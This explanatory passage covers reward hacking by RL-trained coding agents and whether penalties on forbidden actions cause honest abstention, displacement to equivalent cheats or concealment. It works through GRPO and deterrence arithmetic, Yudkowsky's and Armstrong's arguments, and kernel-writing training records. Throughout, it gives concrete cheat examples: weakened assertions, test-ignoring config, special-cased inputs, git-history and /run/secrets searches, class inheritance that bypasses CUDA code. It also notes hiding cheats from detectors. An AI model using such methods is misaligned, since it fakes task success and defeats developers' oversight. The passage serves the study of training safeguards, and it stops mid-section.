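# Penalizing forbidden actions in coding agents, and how agents reach the same ends by other routes

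## What a penalty on a coding agent's actions is

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and submits code to complete a task, such as fixing a bug in an existing program. Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, an automatic test suite scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. The tests are meant to check that the code works, but an agent can sometimes pass them without writing working code, for example by deleting a test that fails. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns the reward without doing the task that the reward should measure.

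Many developers respond to cheating by listing actions the agent must not take. They watch for those actions during training and penalize the agent by subtracting reward when it takes one. Researchers disagree about what this penalty does, since some training runs produce an agent that has stopped cheating and others produce one that cheats in ways the list omits or in places the developers don't check. Much of the disagreement is about arithmetic in the training loop.

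### The training loop

Suppose the task is to fix a function called `minutes`, which turns text into a number of minutes. Given "-1h 30m" it returns -30, because the code applies the minus sign to the hour alone. The right answer is -90. (The slip is a real one: Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, a Microsoft Research report on training a small coding agent, list it among their agent's mistakes.)

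The language model itself only turns text into text. A surrounding program gives the model the task, runs whatever commands the model writes, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a command. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

In Kim and colleagues' set-up, a task has a snapshot of a code repository, a written description of the problem and a set of tests. Some tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the code is correctly repaired, while others already pass and must continue to pass. The agent never sees the new tests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), by contrast, the agent gets a file to complete, `func.py`, and a visible test file, `test.py`, which it is told not to modify. Some of these test files require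 two different outputs for the same input, so no program can pass them legitimately. An agent that can see the tests can edit them or copy answers from them. Hiding the tests removes most of these opportunities, but the agent may still find the published repair somewhere.

When the rollout ends, a grader runs the tests. In the simplest scheme the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes to the model, and a common family of methods, of which group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best known, does so by comparison. The agent attempts the same task several times, eight in Kim and colleagues' runs, and the algorithm gives each rollout an advantage:

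$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes the text the model produced in that rollout, including its commands, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The formula ignores how the agent earned its reward. Because only differences within the group count, a group in which every rollout earns the same reward contributes nothing, as Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out about their own training system in *LEGO-RL*. Suppose that on a hard task, seven honest rollouts fail and one passes by deleting the failing test. The deletion gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest failure about -0.38, so the update reinforces deleting the test. Groups like this come from hard tasks, and Gui found that attempts to cheat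 were rare on easy problems and clustered on the hardest ones.

### What designers forbid

Kim and colleagues published a catalogue of 17 numbered codes for suspicious behaviour, 11 of which are each enough to mark a rollout as a hack. Most of what designers forbid falls under five headings, illustrated here with the `minutes` task.

Editing or deleting tests is the plainest. The agent removes an assertion, marks a test to be skipped, or loosens the expected value until the broken code satisfies it:

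```diff
- assert minutes("-1h 30m") == -90
+ assert minutes("-1h 30m") is not None
```

An agent can also leave every test intact and interfere with the test harness, the code and settings that find, run and score the tests. Two lines in a configuration file are enough to keep one test file from running:

```ini
[pytest]
addopts = --ignore=tests/test_minutes.py
```

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a closely related case, in which the grader calls a function named `run_tests()` and the model learns to supply its own version of that function.

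Special-casing is code that returns the expected answer for the tested inputs and does not solve the general problem:

```python
if text == "-1h 30m":
    return -90
```

Real cases can be harder to spot. Kim and colleagues describe a patch to a mathematics library that switches to a different method for matrices with five or more rows. The reported bug first appears at exactly five rows.

Then there is fetching the published fix. Most training tasks come from real projects whose maintainers repaired the bug long ago, and if the later history is still in the repository, the agent can look the answer up:

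```bash
git log --all --oneline --grep="negative duration"
git show 9f3c2e1 -- src/minutes.py
```

The last heading, banned commands, covers anything the designer has ruled out whatever its purpose, such as network requests, reading credentials or searching the machine outside the project folder. Gui's agents tried commands much like these, apparently hunting for a leftover copy of the answer:

```bash
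find /tmp -name "*.patch"
ls /run/secrets
```

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured how often each behaviour occurred in the rollouts of one of its models during training, and how often the rollouts containing it passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate of those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Mining repository history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
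| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All rollouts | | 60.0% |

Only retrieving the fix was associated with a much higher pass rate. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access where the task did not need it, so the table describes an environment with several routes already blocked. The table also doesn't show that tampering lowers an agent's chances of passing, because an agent that is failing has more reason to tamper.

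### Four ways to intervene

A developer who wants less of this can act on the reward, on the training data, on the environment or on the prompt.

A penalty lowers a rollout's reward when a detector flags a forbidden action in it. The detector may be a rule, classifier, probe or second model. The developer either sets the reward to zero or subtracts an amount from it. That amount may be flat, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), or may grow with the detector's score, as in *hacktrace* (2026).

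Screening uses the same detector but drops the flagged rollout from the update. The model learns nothing from it, good or bad.

A hard block changes the environment so that the action is impossible or earns no reward. For instance, Kim and colleagues' grader overwrites the graded test files before running them, and the developers in *One to More, More to One* (2026) remove later commits from the repository.

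A written instruction only tells the agent what not to do, either in the prompt or in a rules file that it reads at the start. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with an enforcing gate on several commercial coding agents. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found in the repository. In five runs with the file, that token never reached the service, but in one of them the agent sent an administrator's token to a forbidden address and the gate blocked it. Five runs are very few, but the difference in kind is clear enough, because the file may change which actions an agent tries and the gate determines whether they go through.

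The group formula shows how differently the four affect training. Suppose that, of eight rollouts on the `minutes` task, one solves it honestly, one passes by editing the test, and six fail honestly. Suppose also that the detector catches the edit and that, with screening, the algorithm computes the average over the remaining seven.

| Intervention | Advantage of the honest solution | Advantage of the test edit | Advantage of each honest failure |
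|---|---|---|---|
| None, or an instruction the agent ignored | +1.73 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| Reward set to zero, or a hard block | +2.65 | -0.38 | -0.38 |
| Penalty of 2 | +2.00 | -2.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty of 10 | +0.66 | -2.63 | +0.33 |
| Screening | +2.45 | none | -0.41 |

An instruction doesn't change the reward, so if the agent disobeys and passes, training strengthens the disobedience. Setting the reward to zero gives the edit the same reward as an honest failure, and only subtracting a penalty puts it lower. But a very large penalty weakens the rest of the training signal, at least under this kind of update. In the table, a penalty of 10 puts honest failures above the group average, and because the algorithm divides by the spread of the group's rewards, the gap between solving the task and failing it shrinks from 2.31 to 0.33.

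### When a penalty deters

The table assumed that the detector works. Usually it works some of the time. Let $G$ be the reward a hack gains over an honest failure, $d$ the chance that the detector catches the hack, and $P$ the penalty. Count an honest failure as zero. Then a hack earns on average

$$G - dP$$

and it does worse than failing honestly only if

$$P > \frac{G}{d}.$$

With $G = 1$, the penalty must exceed 1.11 if the detector catches nine hacks in ten, and 10 if it catches one in ten. Setting the reward to zero amounts to $P = G$, which on this comparison never deters because $d$ would have to exceed 1. The size of the penalty matters even when the detector stays the same. In *hacktrace*, one detector ended the cheating at a penalty weight of 1 but not at 0.5.

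The same reasoning appears in the economics of deterrence, in which a person offends if the gain exceeds the expected fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey this work in *law, public enforcement of*, and trace the idea of setting fines by dividing by the probability of detection back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The condition applies to a model in training even if the model calculates nothing, because each update makes actions that score above average more likely. Over many groups, an action's average reward determines whether it becomes more or less common.

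Comparing a hack with certain failure is the hardest case for the penalty, though. An honest attempt sometimes succeeds. Detectors also make mistakes in the other direction and flag honest work. If $s$ is the chance that an honest attempt passes and $f$ the chance that the detector wrongly flags it, the honest attempt earns $sG - fP$, and hacking does worse when

$$P > \frac{(1-s)\,G}{d-f}.$$

False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, just as missed hacks do. Polinsky and Shavell report the same result for courts that convict the innocent. If the detector flags honest work as often as hacks, no penalty will deter hacking.

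Wong and colleagues gave their model 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and simulated a detector that was right 90 percent of the time, with errors at random. They put the expected reward of a hack at 0.8 and that of an honest attempt at about 1.25, given that honest attempts solved about 35 percent of problems. Both figures follow from a penalty of 3.0: a hack gets 3.5 less nine tenths of 3.0, and an honest attempt gets 1.55 less one tenth of 3.0. This penalty is below $G/d$, which is 3.33 here, and it makes hacking the worse option only because the model can solve a fair share of the problems. At a solve rate under 20 percent, with the same detector and penalty, hacking would have the higher expected reward. The simple condition, $P > G/d$, is the one to use for tasks the agent cannot do.

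An equivalent action is one outside the forbidden category that gets the same unearned reward. If the detector looks for edits to test files, its chance $d$ of catching a special case in the source code is zero or close to it. As $d$ approaches zero, the penalty needed to deter the action, $G/d$, grows without limit, and at zero no finite penalty is enough. Raising the penalty on test edits leaves the value of special-casing unchanged but makes it more attractive relative to test edits. The agent may still never take up special-casing, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions the agent has tried. If it does try special-casing, the penalty won't prevent training from reinforcing it.

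### Surface, effect and intent

There are broadly three ways to define which actions are forbidden: by an action's surface form (which file it touches, which words the command contains), by its effect on the score, or by what the agent was trying to do.

The surface form of an action is easy to check, but such a check can flag acceptable actions and miss forbidden ones. Editing tests, for example, is a normal part of programming. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked at more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) and found that 23 percent of those by coding agents added or changed test files, against 13 percent of the rest. Dhuri's agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests, so a ban on editing those files would have penalized nearly nine steps in ten. Dhuri also ran a narrower screen for assertions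 removed from an existing test, skip markers added, or a version of the project that passed while the original tests failed. It flagged 45 steps, but in none of them had the agent added a skip marker or produced a version that passed while the original tests failed.

Kim and colleagues met the same problem with a broader set of rules. Their text patterns flagged 546 of 2,499 rollouts, and language-model judges confirmed 31 of those as attempted hacks. A developer who penalized every flagged rollout would have penalized about one in five of all rollouts for work that the judges did not confirm as cheating.

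Special-casing leaves the test files unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* lists hacks contained entirely in the solution, where the code recognizes a test input by its value, length or hash, or inspects the calling program to find out what to return. A detector built to catch one form of hack can miss another. For this reason, the study in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) needed two checks: a language-model judge that read the submitted code and an audit for changed test files.

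Defining the category by effect avoids many of these errors. Kim and colleagues instructed their judges to ask whether the correct repair would make a rewritten assertion true. In one case the correct repair removed an error message, so an agent that replaced the assertion checking for that message with one checking for the new result was doing its job. But this definition requires someone to know the correct repair. It also misses failed attempts, because weakening a test has no effect if the grader overwrites the test files. Kim and colleagues record such attempts as present but not effective.

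Of the three, intent is the closest to what designers mean by cheating and the hardest to observe. Gui counts listing a repository's full history as honest work, even when the list includes later commits, because engineers do this all the time. Searching those later commits for the repair counts as hacking. Both can begin with the same command, so a detector has to infer what the agent is looking for from the commands that follow or from its written reasoning, the text it produces while working. If the penalty is based on written reasoning, training can also lower $d$ by changing what the agent writes without changing what it does.

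### Abstention, displacement and concealment

Suppose a developer penalizes edits to test files, and the detector fires less and less often over weeks of training. On the `minutes` task, three different kinds of agent could produce this decline.

One agent has stopped reward hacking by any route. It either repairs the function or submits code that fails. This is abstention, the outcome the developer wanted, and it includes the honest failures.

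Another leaves the tests alone and writes `if text == "-1h 30m"` into the source. This switch from the penalized action to an equivalent one is called displacement. The detector still identifies test edits accurately, but there are fewer of them to find.

The remaining agent still loosens the assertion, but it now presents the change as correcting an outdated expectation, or makes the change through a helper script that the detector does not read. This is concealment, in which the agent continues the penalized act but the detector catches less of it.

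## The view that penalties push agents to the nearest unpenalized route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that a penalty normally shifts an AI system to a similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. He makes this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Suppose a system ranks its options by some criterion and X comes out on top. The designers don't want X, so they add a penalty that they believe covers X and everything like it. The criterion hasn't changed, and whatever made X score well probably makes similar options score well too. The system's next choice may therefore be X′, the option most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

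Yudkowsky's example is a system built to make people happy. When it plans to give them heroin, the programmers subtract 100 points for administering heroin. The system turns to cocaine, then to a new, unlisted drug, then to a machine that administers heroin on its behalf, then to paying people to do it. The programmers widen the penalty after every step, and eventually the system behaves well again. The problem returns when the system becomes capable enough to think of new options, so good behavior after a patch is weak evidence that the patch fixed the problem.

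A coding agent on the `minutes` task could follow the same path. If the developer penalizes changed assertions, the agent can exclude the test file through a configuration file. If the developer penalizes that too, the agent can special-case the tested input. If a rule then forbids comparisons with test inputs, the agent can recognize the input by its hash.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls problems like this patch-resistant, meaning that most simple fixes make them reappear somewhere else, though they may still have a solution. The entry traces most cases to one of two causes. Sometimes the unwanted behaviour helps with almost any goal, as when a system keeps finding ways around its shutdown button because it achieves more while running. In other cases, the designers want something too complicated to describe simply, and the outcome that scores highest under a simple description isn't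 what they want. The second cause fits coding agents better. A test suite is a short stand-in for "the function works", and many programs that pass it don't work.

Yudkowsky attaches three conditions to the prediction. The system must choose by consequences, or at least run a search that could find X′ for the same reason it found X. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square does the same job. Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of success. Chess programmers have one, so they don't need to keep patching their definition of a winning position. Training a coding agent meets all three conditions fairly well, since reinforcement learning is a search, a command line offers a vast number of actions, and few software projects have an exact specification.

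In a comment under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted that it would matter. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the approach looked "totally doomed". Developers who subtract reward when a coding agent edits tests are using roughly this approach.

### What the penalty does to the odds

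Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that picks its best option. A language model instead gives every possible attempt some probability, and training shifts those probabilities. For one common kind of training, an exact formula gives the final probabilities.

In this kind of training, the developer rewards the model and also charges it for drifting from its starting point. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model makes attempt $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the probability after training, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training then maximizes

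$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof of the solution. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to one, leaves $\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. So

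$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Training weights two attempts with the same reward by the same factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds between them don't change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this a filter because training changes the total probability of the rewarded attempts but not their relative probabilities.

A penalty on test edits therefore can't make special-casing more likely relative to an honest pass. As the probability of test edits falls, the probability of every other action, including failure, rises in proportion to the share it already had. If test edits fall from a share $s$ to a share $s'$, the share of every other action is multiplied by $(1-s')/(1-s)$.

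Under the formula, a rewarded action gains a lot if the model was already fairly likely to take it, regardless of how similar it is to X. Yudkowsky's X′, by contrast, is the option most similar to X. The two versions agree if similar cheats also start out about equally likely, which may often be true but is a separate assumption.

### The same penalty on a hard task and an easy one

In an invented example, the starting model edits the tests in 4 percent of attempts at a hard task, special-cases in 1 percent, passes honestly in 0.1 percent and fails in the rest. On an easy task, it cheats at the same rates but passes honestly in 20 percent of attempts. Any pass earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25, so the formula multiplies the starting probability of each passing attempt by $e^4$, or about 54.6.

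On the hard task, the weights are 2.18 for test edits, 0.55 for special-casing, 0.05 for honest passes and 0.95 for failures. Dividing each weight by the total, 3.73, gives that outcome's share after training. When the developer sets the reward for test edits to zero, their weight drops back to 0.04 and the total falls to 1.59.

| | Hard: start | Hard: no penalty | Hard: edits earn 0 | Easy: start | Easy: no penalty | Easy: edits earn 0 |
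|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit tests | 4.0% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 0.3% |
| Special-case | 1.0% | 14.6% | 34.3% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Honest pass | 0.1% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 20.0% | 75.8% | 89.1% |
| Honest failure | 94.9% | 25.4% | 59.7% | 75.0% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

Special-casing more than doubled on the hard task, but a developer who watches only for test edits would call the penalty a success on both tasks. On the hard task, test edits fell by 56 percentage points, while honest failures rose by about 34 points, special-casing by 20 and honest passes by 2. The penalty did halve total cheating, from 73 percent of attempts to 37 percent. But among the attempts that pass and keep their reward, special cases still outnumber honest solutions ten to one, the same ratio as in the starting model.

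On the easy task, the same penalty hardly changes the probability of special-casing. Most of the probability was already on honest passes, so the penalty had less to remove from test edits, and nearly all of what it removed went to honest passes. Displacement therefore depends on whether the model can solve the task honestly. This is a problem for anyone relying on penalties, because Gui found that agents attempt cheats most often on the tasks they can't solve.

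Raising the penalty doesn't help much. Even an infinite penalty on test edits would remove only the remaining 2.5 percent, and special-casing on the hard task would be 35.2 percent instead of 34.3 percent.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model matters far more. Limiting drift is the usual remedy for reward hacking, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and in the table it is the only reason the model still fails honestly on the hard task. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, failures vanish and the attempts that still earn reward keep their starting proportions relative to each other. With test edits penalized, special-casing then reaches 91 percent on the hard task and 5 percent on the easy one. A developer can get most of this effect without changing $\beta$ by training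 to the optimum and then training again from the result. Each round weights each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.25$ give the same result as one round at 0.125, with 88 percent special-casing on the hard task.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers often train with little or no penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the formula is still a fair first guess for those runs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models without any such penalty and found that reinforcement learning still favoured high-scoring solutions close to the starting model. They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning learns only from outputs the model already produces with some regularity.

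Without the charge, however, the odds between equally rewarded actions no longer stay fixed. For a model that learns each task separately, Li and colleagues give the rate at which they change,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V),$$

where $V$ is the current pass rate on the task and $N$ the number of tasks. Whichever action is ahead pulls further ahead until every attempt passes. On the hard task above, special-casing starts ten times as common as honest passes and would gain on them. On the easy task, honest passes start twenty times as common as special-casing and would gain on it. Dropping the charge for drift thus makes the two tasks differ even more.

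Real models also share parameters across tasks, so an update on one task changes behaviour on others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems. In one environment, a program could earn full reward by passing a few visible example tests. Early in training, most of the programs that passed only those examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and few clearly hard-coded the answers. Both kinds earned the same reward, yet hard-coding came to dominate. A plausible reason is that hard-coding works the same way on every problem, so each success reinforces it on all of them, whereas ordinary wrong solutions differ from problem to problem. If so, the formula understates the danger from an equivalent action that is rare but works on almost any task.

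### Training can only strengthen what the agent tries

A natural reply to Yudkowsky is that a penalty on test edits can't push an agent into special-casing if the agent never tries it. The formula supports this reply. If special-casing on the hard task started at one attempt in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would make up 0.05 percent of attempts after the penalty, and 91 percent would be honest failures.

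Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea on mathematics problems instead of code. They trained a small model whose only reward came from a second language model acting as judge. Some judges accepted junk answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In three training runs of 300 steps, the model never learned to exploit the judge, because it almost never wrote such junk to begin with (19 times in 174,760 responses before training).

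Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that it sometimes produced each of 14 kinds of junk. They calculated each kind's "exposure" by multiplying how often the model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. Of 33 training runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the kind with the highest exposure took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which kind would take over first in only half of those 12 runs.

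They also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of junk, in effect setting its reward to zero. In two of these, the rule rejected the kind that the judge accepted most often, and the kind that had won before won again. In the other two, the rule rejected the previous winner. Another kind took over in both, and the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. This is displacement much as Yudkowsky describes it, although the setup favoured it because the experimenters had planted the alternatives themselves.

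Difficulty mattered here too, with all the exploitation occurring on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, the vulnerable judges accepted well over half of all answers from the start, so many honest answers earned reward alongside any junk. An accepted junk answer on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem.

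For coding agents, the reply depends on the alternatives being rare, and the Qwen Team's counts show that fitting code to visible tests, at least, is common. Even a rare action is more likely to appear when the agent makes more attempts. An action with a probability of 1 percent turns up at least once in 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts, but in 47 percent of groups of 64. Deng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem over that range and found that larger groups could bring hacking on sooner. A low starting rate of hacking is reassuring, but it doesn't reliably predict when hacking will become dominant. In their experiments, some models that hacked more at the outset took longer to reach that point.

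### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, offered a more hopeful reply in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its designers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, then a red one, then a black one as each color is forbidden. Armstrong suggests treating the prohibitions as examples from which the robot can learn not to break vases at all. A more ambitious system might learn from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it also shouldn't imprison children. Armstrong left open whether that could work, and whether the system might learn to manipulate its overseers instead. A later comment under the post, apparently his own, says that he no longer really agrees with the post. He later worked on the related problem of extending a learned concept sensibly to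 unfamiliar situations, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

Yudkowsky had already argued against the suggestion, saying that what people value varies along many dimensions and a set of examples labelled "not this kind" is unlikely to cover them all. Armstrong's readers also objected that learners tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits the examples. The robot should generalize well in the vase case, because "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", but in other cases the unwanted rule is simpler.

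A penalty on test edits looks like one of those other cases. The rule "leave the test files alone" fits every penalized example and is much simpler than "don't pass without solving the problem". A developer could penalize several kinds of cheating, so that no single rule about files fits them all. But "don't do what the detector catches" would still fit every example, and an agent that learned this rule would have learned to hide its cheating.

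The experiment by Li and colleagues shows one modest kind of generalization. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. When the checker accepted the wrong answer on only one problem and rejected it on the other 63, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from about 13 percent to 2.5 percent. The rejections on the other problems had made the model less likely to give that answer even where it was rewarded. This effect disappeared when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, and at a higher learning rate the wrong answer spread. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect of sharing one model across problems.

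For a coding agent, this suggests that penalizing special-casing on most tasks could also reduce it on tasks where the detector misses it. It also suggests first closing the route that works on the most tasks. Li and colleagues compared two fixes that removed equally many errors from the checker, and the model was up to 38 percentage points more accurate with the fix that removed an error common to all problems. But the experiment concerned identical two-digit answers, so it gives no reason to think that penalizing one cheat discourages a different cheat with the same purpose.

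Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came closer to Armstrong's proposal. They trained a language model to devise profitable strategies under simulated regulations, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a patch against it to the prompt, so the model could read a growing list of examples of what the regulators didn't want. A strategy that violated any patch earned nothing.

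In five settings that ran for 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes until the end, and its later strategies often kept the old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patches. In a separate test, multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Training also generalized in an unwanted way, since models trained on historical regulations found more loopholes in unfamiliar regulations than models trained directly on those regulations.

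This is evidence against the idea that a model will infer the purpose of its prohibitions by itself. It is weaker evidence against Armstrong's proposal, which was to make learning the general restriction part of the design. Liu and colleagues rewarded high scores that complied with the letter of the patches, with a bonus for beating the best score so far, but nothing in the reward favoured respecting the patches' purpose.

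### Whether the patches ever run out

If neither reply holds in a given case, the developer has to keep adding patches. A comment under Armstrong's post describes an early example. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame that required some ships to stay back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to make such swaps slower, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

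A more recent experiment, in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), had a better result. An adversary looks for answers that score well on a grading rubric without deserving to, and the rubric is then extended to exclude them. After the first round of repairs, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, as patch resistance would lead one to expect. But over repeated repairs, the exploits' average lead over the honest answer shrank from 0.43 to 0.01 on the paper's normalized scale, and the share of tasks on which the honest answer scored higher rose from 0.1 percent to 33 percent.

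Such repairs lower $G$, the gain from a hack in the deterrence condition, for whole families of hacks, while a penalty on test edits lowers it only for test edits. But the adversary still came out ahead or level on about two thirds of the repaired tasks, and Yudkowsky warns about what happens when a more capable system searches the same space again.

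## Training records in which agents replaced or avoided a penalized act

Several developers have described what their own models did when a particular cheat stopped earning reward. Yudkowsky's happiness system, by contrast, is imaginary, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the junk answers that their model moved between. Most of the developers' accounts come from the narrow job of writing GPU kernels, and a few come from a commercial coding assistant. They describe many cheats and revised rules, but they rarely include how often the agent took the new action before and after the rule, the comparison that would show displacement.

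### Why a kernel writer would cheat

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Most programmers never write kernels and instead call a library such as PyTorch, whose kernels specialists have already tuned. A custom kernel can still be faster, especially if it fuses several operations into one pass to avoid storing intermediate results. Developers write kernels in CUDA, a low-level language, or in Triton, which resembles Python and hides some of the hardware details.

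KernelBench, the usual test, has 250 tasks. In each, the model is given some PyTorch code and must write a faster version using custom kernels. Level 1 tasks contain a single operation, Level 2 tasks a short sequence of operations, and Level 3 tasks a whole network. The grader runs the old and new programs on random inputs, compares their outputs and measures how long each program takes.

The obvious cheat is to call PyTorch again. The output is bound to match, and the program runs exactly as fast as the reference. Whether this pays depends on the reward. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model of that name to write CUDA kernels and settled on this score for a correct answer, with zero for an incorrect one:

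$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

A copy of the reference scores 1.3, while a genuine, correct kernel that takes twice as long scores 0.8. On the `minutes` task, cheating scored higher than failing. Here it also scores higher than many honest successes, because correct kernels are often slow. After training, 46 percent of Kevin's attempts on new tasks (each with up to eight revisions) produced a correct kernel, but only 15 percent produced one that at least matched PyTorch's speed.

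### Banning words

In early experiments with a model of 7 billion parameters, Baronio and colleagues saw three cheats. The model copied the PyTorch call directly. It put a faulty kernel in a `try` block and called PyTorch in the `except` block, which runs when the kernel fails. It also inherited the answer from the reference program, roughly like this:

```python
class ModelReLU(Module):
    ...                    # CUDA implementation
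class ModelReLU(Model):    # Model is the reference program
    pass
```

In Python, the later definition replaces the earlier one, so the CUDA code never runs.

The developers responded to each cheat with a rule about the answer's text. An answer got zero reward if it contained `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, `try` or `except`, or `pass`. Baronio and colleagues list the three cheats together without saying when each appeared or how often, so the model may have used all of them from the start rather than finding a new one after each ban. The `try` block isn't clearly a cheat, since a programmer who doubts that a kernel will compile might well add a fallback.

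All three rules define the forbidden category by surface form. `pass` is Python's ordinary placeholder, so banning it can deny an honest answer its reward. A model can also still use inheritance under the ban, because a class that contains only a docstring needs no `pass`. Baronio and colleagues don't report any model doing this.

They also switched to a stronger model, with 32 billion parameters, because under the group formula, training reinforces hacks most strongly when honest attempts fail. This model cheated too. On Level 2 tasks, it wrote kernels for quick operations, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and left the convolution to PyTorch. The convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the data, was the slow part and the one worth speeding up. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer containing a PyTorch functional operator.

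This episode has more of a sequence, since the developers made the check stricter in response to the partial kernels. The events before the partial kernels are less clear, because the developers had changed the model and don't report which bans were already in force. A model that can write a ReLU kernel but not a convolution kernel would produce the same code without any penalty.

Another loophole came from the order in which KernelBench's grader ran programs. The grader originally ran the reference program first, and the tested kernel could end up reusing the memory that held the reference's answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. Running the tested kernel first closed the loophole without a ban.

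### Requiring a kernel

In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) required a feature instead of banning one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then with reinforcement learning. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if it passed the tests and a rule-based check recognized it as Triton code. To measure the rule's effect, they counted answers without `@triton.jit`, the marker that precedes a Triton kernel, on the benchmarks KernelBench Level 1 and TritonBench-T.

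| Version of the model | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 4 | 4 |
| Then reinforcement learning without the rule | 18 | 25 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the rule | 5 | 6 |

In this controlled comparison, the rule worked as its designers intended. The model learned to skip the kernel when it was rewarded only for passing tests. With the rule in place, the count stayed close to its starting value.

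However, the marker guarantees very little. Li, Wang and colleagues found answers that used a Triton kernel for the ReLU but PyTorch for the convolution, and others that defined a Triton kernel and never called it. In a run that skipped the worked examples, the reward rose even though most of the outputs never called the kernel they defined.

The team didn't count uncalled kernels with and without the rule, so the one controlled comparison covers the penalized act but not its replacement. An uncalled kernel looks like an equivalent action because it contributes nothing to the output and its only apparent use is to satisfy the rule. But the team also describes such poor implementations as very common in all the models it evaluated, including general-purpose models it hadn't trained. The prompt asked every model for Triton code, so a model could write a kernel and fail to connect it to the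 rest of the program, whatever its training had rewarded.

### The criticism of syntax checks

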